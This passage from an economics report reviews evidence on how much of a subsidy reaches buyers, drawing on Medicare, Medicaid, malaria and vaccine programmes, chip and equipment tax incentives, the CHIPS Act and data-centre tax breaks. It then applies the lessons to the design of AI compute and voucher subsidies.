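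Even fully competitive insurers cannot pass on the whole subsidy if lower premiums attract people who are more expensive to treat than existing members, because average costs then rise. Cabral and colleagues measured this effect by looking at who switched plans. An extra $50 a month raised the private plans' share of Medicare members by 4.7 percentage points, and the average monthly cost of people who stayed in the public plan rose by about $3.54. The people who left were therefore somewhat cheaper to treat than those who stayed, though more expensive than the private plans' existing members. The researchers calculated that this difference in costs would have reduced pass-through to 85% in a perfectly competitive market. Patient selection therefore explains about 15 of the 46 cents that patients did not receive, with a wide margin of error, and market power probably explains most of the rest.

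### Why later studies find less

Duggan, Starc and Vabson (2016), in *Who Benefits when the Government Pays More?*, found that only about one-eighth of a higher payment reached patients. They studied the same programme in 2007–2011, when insurers in larger metropolitan areas still received about 10.5% more because of the old floors. They compared 348 counties in metropolitan areas of 100,000 to 600,000 people, on either side of the 250,000-person threshold, rather than following counties through a change in the law. Insurers above the threshold received about $69 a month more per member, while patients' expected costs were only about $8 lower.

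Both results are consistent with a rate of about 40%, because Duggan and colleagues can rule out only rates of 49% or more, and Cabral and colleagues cannot rule out rates as low as 37%. A comparison between places is also more easily distorted by lasting differences between them. Duggan and colleagues checked for this by looking at counties where the floors did not apply and at the years before 2001, and the results stayed broadly similar.

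The market had also changed, because by 2007 insurers could sell a type of plan that did not need its own network of doctors, which made entry cheap. Counties above the threshold had 1.8 more insurers on average, and the share of Medicare members in private plans was 13 percentage points higher. Entry helped buyers less than it does in Peitz and Reisinger's model, perhaps because some of the extra money covered the new insurers' costs. Humana, a large insurer that already operated in most of these markets, passed on 19% of the extra money, while the other insurers together passed on almost none. Advertising for Medicare products was also higher where payments were higher.

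Duggan and colleagues estimate that insurers kept about 22% of extra payments as profit, based on a jump in insurers' share prices in April 2013, when the government announced higher payments than investors expected. The figure therefore depends on a guess about what investors expected. If it is roughly right, much of the money neither reached patients nor became profit. Suppliers that pass little of a subsidy on to buyers do not necessarily profit from it, because they may spend it on competing for customers. In the most competitive fifth of markets, nearly all the money reached patients.

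A third estimate lies between the other two. *Pricing and Pass-Through in Response to Subsidies and Competition* (Pelech and Song, 2023) covers 2006 to 2019, when insurers could bid below or above a maximum set by the government for each county. If an insurer bid below the maximum, patients received part of the gap as extra benefits or lower charges, and the government kept the rest. When the maximum rose by a dollar, insurers raised their bids by 62 cents and patients gained 25 cents. The government therefore spent 87 cents more, of which patients received about 29%.

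After the Affordable Care Act of 2010 reduced the maximum, insurers cut their bids by 57 cents and patients lost 26 cents for each dollar of the reduction. The results were similar for increases and cuts, which gives some support to using evidence from subsidy cuts, such as the British housing study, to predict the effects of new subsidies. Insurers left premiums almost unchanged after the cuts and made larger cuts to benefits that patients were less likely to notice.

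### Drug plans that can steer patients

Duggan and Scott Morton, in *The Effect of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical Prices and Utilization*, found that insurance lowered drug prices in 2006, when Medicare began subsidising private drug plans under Part D. Insurance might be expected to raise prices, because a patient who pays only a quarter of the bill has less reason to avoid an expensive drug.

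Each plan has a formulary, a list of the drugs it covers and what patients pay for them. If two drugs treat the same condition, the plan can offer to favour the maker that gives it the better price. A patient who pays cash cannot bargain this way because she rarely knows which drugs are equivalent, her doctor rarely knows what they cost, and her purchases are too small to matter to the manufacturer.

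Duggan and Scott Morton compared price changes between 2003 and 2006 for 548 branded drugs to see which effect was stronger. Before Part D, Medicare members made up 73% of the people taking Plavix, a drug for patients at risk of heart attack or stroke, but only 27% of those taking the antidepressant Zoloft. If Part D lowered prices, the price of a drug like Plavix should have risen less than that of a drug like Zoloft. The estimates imply that, after inflation, the price of a drug used only by Medicare members would have stayed about the same, while the price of one used only by other people would have risen by 14%.

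The effect came from patients who had previously paid cash. Relative prices did not fall significantly for drugs used mainly by Medicare members who already had insurance, which suggests that the new plans' bargaining mattered more than a general trend in medicines for older people. Relative prices also did not fall for drugs with one close substitute or none. The law required plans to cover at least two drugs in each class, so the makers of these drugs knew that a plan could not drop them.

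These results cover only the programme's first year, when manufacturers were still adjusting. Duggan and Scott Morton (2011) extended the analysis to 2009 in *The Medium-Term Impact of Medicare Part D on Pharmaceutical Prices* and found that the price declines persisted.

### When buyers do not respond to the price

Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows what can happen without that bargaining. Its patients pay almost nothing for their medicines, and it covered nearly every approved drug in the years that economists studied. For branded drugs, it paid manufacturers a set fraction of the average price that other customers paid, usually about 85%. A manufacturer that raised its price to everyone else therefore earned more from Medicaid too, without losing Medicaid sales.

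The earlier monopoly example, in which the company has a unit cost of €20 and charges €60, can show the effect. Suppose a public programme buys 20 units whatever the price, and pays 85% of what other customers pay. The company's most profitable price for those other customers rises to €68.50. They buy 31.5 units instead of 40 and are worse off, even though the programme takes nothing from them directly.

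Duggan and Scott Morton (2006), in *The Distortionary Effects of Government Procurement*, studied how Medicaid's share of a drug's revenue was related to its price among the 200 best-selling drugs in 1997 and in 2002. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the average price was 7% higher in 1997 and 10% higher in 2002. Doctors could also produce this pattern by prescribing expensive drugs more freely to patients who do not pay for them. To account for this, the researchers used differences in how common Medicaid coverage was among people with each illness, which should not depend on a drug's price, and got similar results. They found no such link for generic drugs, whose makers have little power over prices. They estimate that without Medicaid's pricing rule, other patients' prescriptions would have cost 13.3% less on average in 2002.

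Medicaid also refused to pay for price increases above inflation, but the limit applied to each version of a drug separately. A company could avoid it by introducing a new strength, or a capsule instead of a tablet, at a higher starting price. Among newer drugs, those with larger sales to Medicaid gained more new versions.

Another rule entitled Medicaid to the lowest price that a manufacturer offered any buyer, if that was below its usual discounted price. This made it more expensive for manufacturers to offer discounts to private buyers. *Profiting from Most-Favored-Customer Procurement Rules* (Feng, Hwang and Maini, 2023) estimates that removing the rule would have reduced other buyers' drug spending by a further 3.5% in 2010, though Medicaid would probably have paid more. A government can therefore get a low price for its own programme partly at other buyers' expense.

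### A malaria subsidy paid to manufacturers

The Affordable Medicines Facility – malaria tested whether a subsidy could pass through a whole supply chain. The Global Fund, an international health financing organisation, launched it in 2010 in seven African countries, with separate pilots for mainland Tanzania and Zanzibar. The fund negotiated prices with the makers of artemisinin combination therapies, the most effective malaria medicines, and paid them most of the price directly. Importers paid the small remainder and could resell the medicines to wholesalers, who supplied private shops. Each firm in the chain could keep some of the subsidy.

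*Improving Access To Malaria Medicine Through Private-Sector Subsidies In Seven African Countries* (2014) uses price data from 19,625 private retailers. In six of the eight pilots, the price of the subsidised medicines fell by about $1.30 to $4.30 per adult treatment and retailers' markups fell by about 30 cents to $1, so shops there did not absorb the subsidy. The programme published recommended retail prices, and the study suggests that telling customers what they should pay can limit shops' market power. The study had no comparison group of countries without the subsidy, although prices of other malaria medicines changed by less over the same period.

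Results varied between countries partly because the programme did. Tougher and Hanson (2012), in *Independent Evaluation (IE) of Phase 1 of the Affordable Medicines Facility*, give these figures for four of the pilots:

| Pilot | Doses delivered per person at risk, 2010–11 | Share delivered to private buyers | Months from first delivery to midpoint of final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 1.01 | 94.3% | 15.5 |
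| Kenya | 0.90 | 49.6% | 15 |
| Mainland Tanzania | 0.31 | 62.3% | 13.5 |
| Zanzibar | 0.19 | 62.2% | 6.5 |

Multiplying the first two columns shows that private buyers in Ghana received about eight times as many doses per person at risk as those in Zanzibar. The Zanzibar survey also came much sooner after deliveries began. Someone who compared only the final prices could mistake a difference in supply or timing for a difference in how much of the subsidy shops kept.

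### A vaccine subsidy with a price ceiling

Governments and the Gates Foundation used a stricter arrangement for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. In 2009 they launched an "advance market commitment", a promise of $1.5 billion to subsidise future purchases. To qualify, each manufacturer had to commit to supply a fixed number of doses a year to poorer countries for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it received a share of the $1.5 billion, paid as an extra $3.50 on each early dose until its share ran out.

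The annual target was 200 million doses, so a company that promised 30 million a year could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That covered the extra payment on about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million it would deliver over ten years. If it charged the maximum price, its revenue averaged $4.25 a dose, including the subsidy. Because the maximum price applied throughout, the company could not raise its price in response to the subsidy, and the supply commitment gave it a reason to build more capacity.

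A ceiling prevents price increases but does not guarantee that the starting price is low. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which signed the first agreements, received most of the money. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that donors were overpaying two profitable companies for vaccines the companies had already developed for rich countries. It called for a price of $5 per child for all three doses, about half what the ceiling allowed. The companies did not publish their production costs, so outsiders could not check how much of the price was profit. In 2020 the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply a competing vaccine at $2 a dose. This suggests that the ceiling was eventually well above the price a new supplier needed, but it does not show that anyone could have supplied the vaccine at that price ten years earlier.

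Supporters of the commitment point to how quickly children received the vaccine. Michael Kremer, an economist who helped develop the idea, and two colleagues found that coverage in the eligible countries caught up with the world average about five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. A comparison with one other vaccine is weak evidence that the commitment caused the difference, but coverage is the right outcome to measure, since the main aim for these late-stage products was to increase supply.

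### Which mechanisms carry over to AI

The Part D results suggest that who buys can matter as much as the size of the subsidy. Firms that each spend their own AI voucher resemble patients paying cash. India's tender for GPU-hours is closer to a drug plan, because one buyer negotiates for many users and can exclude a provider. Such a buyer should have the most leverage when buying access to open models, because many companies host them. It would have less leverage over a supplier whose customers have built their software around its chips, much as drug plans had little leverage over the makers of medicines without close substitutes.

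Steering customers to a rival works only if the rival has spare capacity. A drug company can usually make more pills at little extra cost, but a cloud provider that has already rented out all its GPUs gains nothing from being offered more customers. During a shortage, the vaccine commitment is the better comparison because it paid for additional supply as well as purchases.

The Medicaid effect occurs only when a programme accounts for a substantial share of a supplier's sales, and few AI subsidies do. It is more likely with a local provider that depends on subsidised customers, especially if the subsidy covers nearly the whole bill. New versions may be a bigger problem for AI than for medicines. A drug maker needs regulatory approval for a new version, whereas an AI company can release a new model whenever it likes, so a price limit tied to one named model could soon apply to a product that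 few customers still want.

AI subscriptions may have a similar problem to patient selection. If a subsidy attracts customers who use a flat-fee service unusually heavily, the supplier's average cost rises, and it may keep its price up for that reason. Someone who looked only at the subscription price could wrongly conclude that the supplier had captured the subsidy.

Drug patents make medicines an imperfect comparison for AI. A patent gives a drug company a legal monopoly that ends on a known date, after which generic versions can lower the price quickly. A leading AI model may face a close rival within months. A chip company's advantage has no clear end date because it does not depend on patents alone.

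Medicare's rules also limit the comparison with insurance. The government sets a separate payment for each county, requires plans to cover a standard set of benefits and makes them accept every eligible applicant. Cloud and model suppliers have no such obligations, and many charge one list price across countries. The pass-through rates of 13% and 74% measured in American counties are evidence that competition affects who gains from a subsidy, but they are not estimates for a cloud market with one or three providers.

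## Evidence from semiconductor and equipment subsidies

Governments usually support chips by paying companies to make them, whereas most AI adoption programmes pay firms to use them. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) examined 58 semiconductor policies from 2010 to 2022, 34 of which aimed to expand or improve production, for example by paying for new factories.

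### Paying buyers or adding capacity

Suppose chip makers sell 10 million chips a year at €1,000 each, their factories are running at full capacity, and the elasticity of demand is 1. If a government pays buyers €20 a chip, the list price rises to €1,020 and the chip makers gain the entire €200 million subsidy. If the government instead pays for a factory that adds 2% to world output, the price must fall by about 2% for customers to buy the extra chips. Buyers then save about €200 million a year, and the existing chip makers lose about the same amount.

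The price falls by less if existing chip makers respond by producing less or cancelling expansion plans. In a competitive market, the percentage fall is roughly the percentage added to capacity divided by εD + εS. The 2% factory therefore lowers the price by 1.6% if the elasticity of supply is 0.25, but by 0.4% if it is 4. A new factory helps buyers most when other suppliers cannot expand, which is also when a subsidy paid to buyers helps them least.

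Chip factories take years to open. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A factory under construction adds to demand for lithography machines and construction workers but supplies no chips, so equipment makers and builders can gain years before chip buyers do.

The delay matters for subsidies to buyers too. Suppose the elasticity of demand is 1, and the elasticity of supply is 0.1 for four years and 4 afterwards. Buyers would keep 9% of the subsidy in the first four years and 80% after that. A four-year programme would therefore give buyers 9% of the money, while an eight-year programme with the same annual budget would give them about 45%.

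### Do investment tax credits raise equipment prices?

An investment tax credit lets a firm subtract part of the cost of new equipment from its tax bill. The United States offered one for much of the period between 1962 and 1986. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee compared price changes across types of equipment with changes in their tax treatment. He estimated that a 10% credit raised prices by 3.5% to 7%, which would leave buyers with about 30% to 65% of the credit. Prices rose most for equipment with long order backlogs or little competition from imports, as the competitive formula predicts.

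Later studies mostly disagree. *Tax Incentives, Supply Shocks and Equipment Prices* (2000) argues that tax incentives happened to change at the same time as equipment makers' costs. It finds no link between the incentives and equipment prices after accounting for the makers' input costs.

House, Mocanu and Shapiro (2017), in *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives*, extended the data to cover 1959 to 2009. They combined tax credits with the value of depreciation deductions, which let a firm subtract the cost of equipment from its taxable profit. When this combined subsidy rose by one percentage point, equipment purchases rose by 1.8% to 2.0% and American production by 1.1% to 1.2%, but prices hardly changed. They reproduced Goolsbee's result with the original data and period, so the difference came mainly from the extra years and later revisions to the official statistics.

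Imports help explain why prices did not rise. They grew from the equivalent of less than 5% of American equipment investment in 1967 to more than 50% in 2015, so foreign factories could meet much of the extra demand. House and colleagues estimate that about half of the stimulus went to foreign producers. Buyers kept nearly all of the subsidy, but American manufacturers gained less business than Congress may have hoped.

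These results are good evidence that the supply of ordinary equipment is elastic, at least on average, but weaker evidence about AI chips. House and colleagues left computers and software out of their price estimates because technological progress changes those prices quickly. A firm that wants a lathe can choose among factories in many countries, whereas TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips. Goolsbee's findings for equipment with long backlogs and few imports may therefore be a better guide to a chip shortage than the later averages.

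Firms also cannot import buildings, as they can ordinary equipment. House and colleagues found that tax incentives did raise the price of business structures, although the size of the effect varied widely with the method. This suggests that a tax break for building data centres is more likely to raise local construction costs than a tax break for office furniture is to raise furniture prices.

A temporary tax break can raise prices even when supply is elastic. A company that will use a building for 40 years loses little by starting construction a year early, so a tax break that is about to expire can bring forward many projects. *Temporary Investment Tax Incentives* shows that for long-lived goods, the full value of the tax break must appear either in higher market prices or in higher costs inside the firm, such as the disruption of expanding too fast. A price rise after a temporary tax break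 is therefore weak evidence that supply is inelastic. The argument applies better to buildings and power connections than to GPUs, which can lose much of their value within a few years.

### When the scarce input is people

Research subsidies can raise pay instead of prices. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) points out that most research and development (R&D) spending goes on salaries, and that the number of scientists cannot grow quickly. Using a large American household survey, Goolsbee found that government R&D spending significantly raised scientists' and engineers' wages, especially in fields related to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

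Higher pay makes research subsidies look more effective than they are. If spending rises by 10% but wages rise by 3%, the amount of research grows by only about 7%, so measuring the effect by spending would overstate it by more than 40%. Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of the effects of R&D policy may be 30% to 50% too high. Companies without government contracts must also pay the higher wages, so some of them do less research.

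In the same way, a government that funded dozens of AI projects at once might mostly help them hire scarce engineers from one another. The engineers would gain even if chip prices stayed the same.

### Data-centre tax breaks

Robinson (2026), in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*, reports that 38 to 40 of the 50 American states do not charge sales tax on the servers and cooling equipment that data centres buy. These exemptions have cost much more than the states expected. The table uses figures from Bloomberg Government, from AutoInformed's summary of a 2026 report by the campaign group Good Jobs First, and from TechRadar's *A torrent of states are repealing data center tax exemptions*.

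| State | Earlier estimate | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About $100 million a year | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 | Bloomberg Government |
| Texas | $130 million | Over $1 billion in fiscal 2025 | Bloomberg Government |
| Georgia | About $330 million | $2.5 billion forecast for fiscal 2026 | AutoInformed |
| Ohio | $136 million | $1.6 billion | TechRadar |

Texas expects the cost of its data center tax break to keep growing. Gainey (2026), in *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state*, reports a projected cost of more than $3 billion for the 2028–29 two-year budget period. The national cost of such tax breaks is unknown because 14 states do not publish what they lose, according to News From The States.

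The National Taxpayers Union, which favours lower taxes, argues that these exemptions are not subsidies, because states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax. This objection matters for judging whether the exemptions are fair to other businesses, but it matters less for working out who gains, because an exemption lowers the cost of a server and can raise demand whether or not it counts as a subsidy.

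By inference, an exemption in one state should barely affect chip prices, but exemptions in most states together could raise them. Suppose exemptions save data centres 6% on servers, the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and the elasticity of supply is 0.1. If the exemptions cover 2% of world purchases, the list price rises by 0.1%. If they cover half, it rises by 2.5%, so data centres with an exemption pay 3.5% less than they would with no exemptions, and everyone else pays 2.5% more. Once supply has time to expand and its elasticity reaches 4, the list price is only about 0.3% higher than it would be with no exemptions.

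A tax exemption is also a percentage subsidy, so if a memory shortage raises the price of a server by 20%, the state gives up 20% more tax on it. The extra cost in the table may therefore come partly from higher server prices and partly from growth in the number of data centres.

Local landowners could gain too. An operator that saves tax in one state can afford to pay more for a site there, and sites with enough power are scarce. The landowner would gain less if the operator could find a similar site in another state with the same exemption. Data on rents and land prices near new data centres would help researchers estimate how much of the saving operators keep.

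Several states have begun to reduce these benefits. TechRadar reports that Ohio, Illinois and Arizona stopped offering their exemptions in mid-2026, and that losing an exemption could raise data-centre costs by 7% or more. Virginia kept its exemption but introduced a tax on the electricity that data centres use (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*). The tax will recover part of the money the state gives up. Governor Bob Ferguson wants to end Washington's last exemption for new data centres, but this would need the legislature's approval.

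### Faster tax write-offs for chips

Federal tax law lowers the cost of AI chips in another way. Firms would ordinarily deduct the cost of a server from their taxable profits over six tax years, but a 2025 law lets them deduct all of it in the first year. The total deduction is the same, so the benefit comes from getting it sooner. House and colleagues measure the combined tax subsidy as

tax credit rate + z × tax rate,

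where z is the present value of the deductions for each dollar spent, after allowing for interest.

At an interest rate of 7%, z is about 0.89 under the ordinary schedule and 1 with an immediate deduction. With the federal corporate tax rate at 21%, the faster write-off is worth about 2.3 cents per dollar spent, or $23 million on a $1 billion server order. If the write-off covered half of world purchases during a shortage, the list price would rise by about 1%, using the elasticities in the sales-tax example. A young AI company with no taxable profit would get little immediate benefit from the write-off but still pay the higher price.

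### The CHIPS Act

The main American subsidy for chip production is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. It committed $52.7 billion in public money, according to The American Prospect, and Goldberg and colleagues list $39 billion of that as support for the industry. The rest was mostly for research. The law created a separate tax credit worth 25% of what companies spent on qualifying factories and equipment. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit to 35% for factories and equipment that enter service from 2026.

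On $10 billion of qualifying spending, the higher rate increases the credit from $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion. The extra $1 billion was largely a windfall for a company already building its factory, but it could lead a company that was still undecided to build.

The original grant terms let the government recover some of the money. A company that received more than $150 million had to share part of any cash flow above an agreed forecast, with the total capped at 75% of its grant. The rule covered only unexpected gains, so a company that accurately forecast high profits owed nothing.

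In August 2025 the government replaced this arrangement for Intel. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, reports that the government took about 10% of the company in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won. The deal also removed the profit-sharing terms from $2.2 billion that Intel had already received.

The government got 433.3 million shares at about $20.50 each. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, values them at about $61 billion in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. Even the lower figure is about $15 billion more than the grants. Taxpayers therefore have a large paper gain, mostly at the expense of Intel's other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company than they would if it had received the grants as planned. One of them, Richard Paisner, is suing Intel's board and the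 Commerce Department, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

Intel's share price is a poor measure of what the subsidy achieved, because it also depends on the company's products and on investors' enthusiasm for AI. A shareholding also does not make chips cheaper, and it gives the government a financial interest in high chip prices, even though its own computing programmes would benefit from low ones.

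The Commerce Department has since extended the approach. Nazzaro (2026) reports in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* that the department plans to give seven companies a combined $874 million in exchange for minority stakes. They include the chip maker GlobalFoundries and several equipment makers. Senator Todd Young, who drafted the foundation of the CHIPS Act, has said that Congress never intended the law to give the government a major stake in a company.

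Chip makers have received money from the CHIPS Act, including foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung. Equipment makers probably gained too, because a new factory needs their machines whether or not it later makes a profit. States with new factories gain jobs, but some of those jobs would otherwise have gone to other states. The effect on chip buyers is the hardest to measure, because some of the factories will not open for years and strong AI demand has pushed up prices in the meantime.

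### Learning by doing and gains abroad

A production subsidy can also lower prices because chip makers improve with practice, which economists call "learning by doing". When a factory starts making a new type of chip, many of the first ones are faulty. Engineers gradually find the causes, and the cost of each working chip falls.

Goldberg and colleagues estimated how foundries' costs relate to their past production. Foundries are factories that manufacture other firms' chip designs. The price data come from a survey by the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry group, in which companies that design chips but do not make them report what they paid foundries. The data include 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019 and cover about a fifth of the wafers (discs of silicon that hold many chips) that such companies bought. They exclude memory chips. The researchers used a model of demand and competition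 to estimate each foundry's markup, then subtracted it from the price to get the cost.

In the model, cost is proportional to H^γ. A foundry's experience, H, is

H = 1 + its past output of the same technology + α × its past output of other technologies + μ × other countries' past output of the same technology.

The estimates are −0.36 for γ, 0.18 for α and 0.14 for μ. They imply that costs fall by about 22% each time experience doubles, and that a foundry learns about seven times as much from making a wafer itself as from one made abroad.

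Suppose an American foundry and a foreign one each have 100 units of experience, and a subsidy leads the American one to make 50 more units. The American foundry's costs fall by about 14%. The foreign foundry's experience rises by 7 units and its costs fall by about 2.4%, although its own government has paid nothing.

The estimated learning rate depends heavily on these spillovers. It is 4.5% if each foundry learns only from its own output of one technology, and 12.4% if it also learns from its other technologies. Adding learning across borders raises it to 22.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.4% to 27.9%. The main evidence for cross-border learning is that countries that started making a technology later charged lower prices from the beginning. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule out other reasons for the lower prices, such as temporary subsidies for new producers, but they found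 the same pattern for several countries.

Customers abroad can gain even if foreign foundries learn nothing. Most foundry customers are in other countries, so a subsidy in Taiwan or South Korea can lower costs for an American chip designer. Foundries also pass on part of the benefit early by cutting prices to win orders and gain experience. The researchers estimate that prices would have been about 9% higher in Taiwan, and about 2% higher in Japan, if foundries had ignored the value of experience when setting prices.

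Suppliers may also gain, and may help spread what foundries learn. When an equipment maker such as ASML solves a problem with one foundry, it can use the solution with the next. Goldberg and colleagues suggest this as a possible route for spillovers, though they cannot confirm it with their data. They also stress that companies can refuse to share technology. In that case, a foreign foundry would face a stronger competitor without learning much from it.

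These estimates describe how costs fall, but do not show how foundries, customers and countries share the total gain from a subsidy. The researchers have left that for later simulations, which will include a "subsidy race" between two governments. The data also end before the AI boom, and a foundry with a long queue of customers has less reason to cut its price when its costs fall.

### Do high profits lead to lower prices later?

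These results offer some support for the argument that a supplier's gain from a subsidy eventually helps buyers. More production brings more experience, and capacity can outlast the subsidy. In the model House and colleagues use, American equipment production stays above its normal level after a temporary tax incentive ends. Goldberg and colleagues also find that every successful follower country they know of had an aggressive industrial policy when its chip industry was young.

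That is a stronger argument for helping new producers than for letting established ones keep a subsidy meant for their customers. A company with plenty of cash builds a factory if it expects enough future sales to justify the cost, and extra profit from last year's sales does little to change that decision. Extra profit matters more to a small cloud company that struggles to borrow. Zwick and Mahon, cited by House and colleagues, found that firms with limited access to finance responded most strongly to faster tax write-offs.

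Some large companies have continued to invest without additional support. In March 2025 TSMC added $100 billion to its planned American investment without a new grant, although it could still expect tax credits and faced the threat of tariffs. In early 2026 Microsoft said it would decline tax breaks in an Indiana county, according to Power 107's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks*. Microsoft's decision is weak evidence about other companies, especially since it also wanted to improve its relations with local residents.

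State evaluations differ widely on how much investment tax exemptions for data centres attract. A 2022 evaluation for Georgia's state auditors estimated that 70% of the investment would have happened without the exemption. In 2019, Virginia's legislative auditors estimated that 90% of the investment there would not have happened without one. Both could be right, because Virginia was competing with other states for data centres that companies would have built somewhere. Neither estimate measures how much the exemptions added to the world's supply of computing.

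The difference greatly affects how much buyers gain. In the earlier example, a factory that added 2% to world capacity lowered chip prices by 1.6% when the elasticity of supply was 0.25, which saved buyers about €160 million a year. If 70% of that capacity would have existed anyway, the subsidy saves them about €48 million a year. A country that buys 3% of the world's chips would get about €1.4 million of that each year, starting when the factory opens.

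## Setting the terms of a subsidy and checking who gained

Subsidised chip factories take years to affect prices, but the rules of an AI adoption programme can affect who gains as soon as subsidised purchases begin. Researchers have tested few of these rules in AI programmes, so the evidence for most of them comes from economic models and other markets.

### Fixed sums and percentages

An official designing a subsidy must decide early whether to pay a fixed sum per unit or a percentage of the bill. A fixed sum gives a supplier with market power less reason to raise its price, as the monopoly example showed. However, it needs a unit that is comparable across products, and a GPU-hour is not. Suppose an old chip rents for €2 an hour, and a new one that does three times as much work rents for €5. The new chip is cheaper, at €1.67 for the work the old one does in an hour. A subsidy of €1 an hour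 cuts the cost of that work to €1 on the old chip and €1.33 on the new one, so it pushes firms towards the less efficient chip.

Setting a separate sum for each type of chip avoids this, but someone has to keep the sums up to date. The updates should follow the prices that unsubsidised customers pay. If they follow recipients' bills instead, a supplier that raises its price this year gets a larger subsidy next year.

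Percentages are simpler for services with no natural unit, but they are risky when the buyer's own share is small. The OECD's *Korea’s AI Voucher Programme* describes a scheme that covers up to 80% of a small firm's AI project. The firm can contribute partly in kind, so its cash payment can be as low as 2–5% of the cost. In the part of the scheme for very small businesses, the supplier pays the private share. If the government pays 80%, a supplier willing to do a job for ₩80 million can quote ₩100 million, collect ₩80 million and count the other ₩20 million as its contribution without giving anything up. The agency running the scheme reviews project budgets, but this protects the government only if the reviewers know what the work should cost.

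Minimum project sizes can also raise prices. Luxembourg refunds 70% of the cost of AI projects with quotes between €3,000 and €25,000, according to Guichet.lu's *SME Packages*. A firm with a €2,500 project gets no refund, but if the provider quotes €3,000 for the same work, the firm pays only €900 and the provider receives €500 more. A lower minimum would reduce the problem but bring in more small claims to process.

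### Price ceilings and reference prices

A price ceiling is the most that a supplier may charge a subsidised customer. A reference price is the most that the government will count when it calculates the subsidy, and the supplier may charge more. Suppose a scheme refunds half of what a firm pays for a GPU-hour, up to a reference price of €2. If the provider raises its price from €2 to €2.60, the firm's cost rises from €1 to €1.60, compared with €1.30 under a 50% refund with no reference price. The firm therefore has more reason to look for another provider, but it bears the whole increase if it cannot find one.

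A price ceiling protects the firm better when the provider wants its business. During a shortage, the provider can sell to someone else at the market price. The vaccine commitment avoided this problem by combining its ceiling with a ten-year promise to supply. A compute programme could do the same by reserving capacity in advance, though it would have to pay for unused hours.

Price ceilings also need enforcement. Trachtman (2026), in *Designing and Implementing Fertilizer Subsidy Programs*, notes that governments often set maximum retail prices when they subsidise fertiliser suppliers, but farmers in some places say shops regularly charge more. Trachtman also describes schemes that pay the retailer only after a verified sale to a registered farmer. Cloud bills make such sales easier to record, but a small supplier that has to wait for its money may raise its price, as some Spanish petrol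 stations seem to have done.

### How suppliers can get around a price limit

A supplier can obey a price cap and still take part of the subsidy by changing terms that the cap does not cover. Discounts are the easiest to change. If a firm used to get 15% off a list price of €2, ending the discount raises what it pays from €1.70 to €2 without changing the list price. The supplier can also charge more for storage or support, or offer the capped price only to customers who sign a three-year contract.

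Lower quality has much the same effect as a higher price. If a provider interrupts subsidised jobs to make room for other customers, and a tenth of the hours produce nothing useful, a price of €2 an hour becomes about €2.22 per useful hour. A model developer could likewise give subsidised users slower responses or tighter limits on use.

A developer can also publish less of the information that would help customers move to a rival, as in the model by Xu and colleagues. But requiring full openness in return for the subsidy may backfire. In the same model, a developer may charge a low fee now to keep a customer for later. If it would lose that customer anyway once it has to be fully open, it no longer has a reason to keep the fee low, so it charges more.

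One way to limit evasion is to apply the price rule to the whole cost of a standard task, such as training a particular model on a particular dataset, with support and data transfer included. Running these tasks as tests would cost money, and suppliers might tune their services to do well on them.

### Tenders and supplier lists

Officials who do not know what price to set can use a tender to find one. This works best when several bidders have spare capacity. India's compute tender asked providers to match the lowest bid, which spreads a low price across many suppliers. But it gives companies less reason to bid low, because one that bids high can still take part by matching the lowest bid. Giving the lowest bidder a larger share of the work would strengthen competition, but the programme would then depend more on one company.

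Tendered prices can also go out of date. Suppose a tender fixes the price of a GPU-hour at €2 for two years and the government pays 40%, so users pay €1.20. If market prices fall by 25% a year, an unsubsidised customer would pay about €1.13 by the end of the second year. Recipients would then be better off leaving the programme. Shorter contracts, or prices linked to a market index, would prevent this, although an index would also pass on price increases.

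Officials often restrict subsidies to certain suppliers to prevent fraud and keep out poor products. The UK's Help to Grow: Digital voucher shows how a narrow list can deter applicants. RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023) reports that none of the stakeholders it interviewed thought the range of software was sufficient, and an official said people left the website when they saw that major brands were missing. In a survey of applicants, 63% were satisfied with the choice, but the survey left out people who had not applied.

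A long list of registered suppliers doesn't guarantee competition. In 2023 Korea had more than 2,000 of them and funded 251 projects. Buyers normally choose a supplier and apply together with it, so the two can agree on a price before the agency sees the project. Requiring a second quote would help, but it would mean more paperwork for small firms.

Having no list can cause problems too. The UK's Flexible AI Upskilling Fund paid up to half the cost of AI training and left firms to find their own courses. *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026), which Ipsos carried out for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that some firms struggled to do so and suggested offering a list of approved courses. A register that any qualified supplier can join at any time would give firms guidance without protecting the suppliers already on it. Italy's voucher for cloud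 services and cybersecurity uses a register of prequalified suppliers, according to the OECD. How far that register limits prices depends partly on how easily new suppliers can join.

### Credits that firms can take elsewhere

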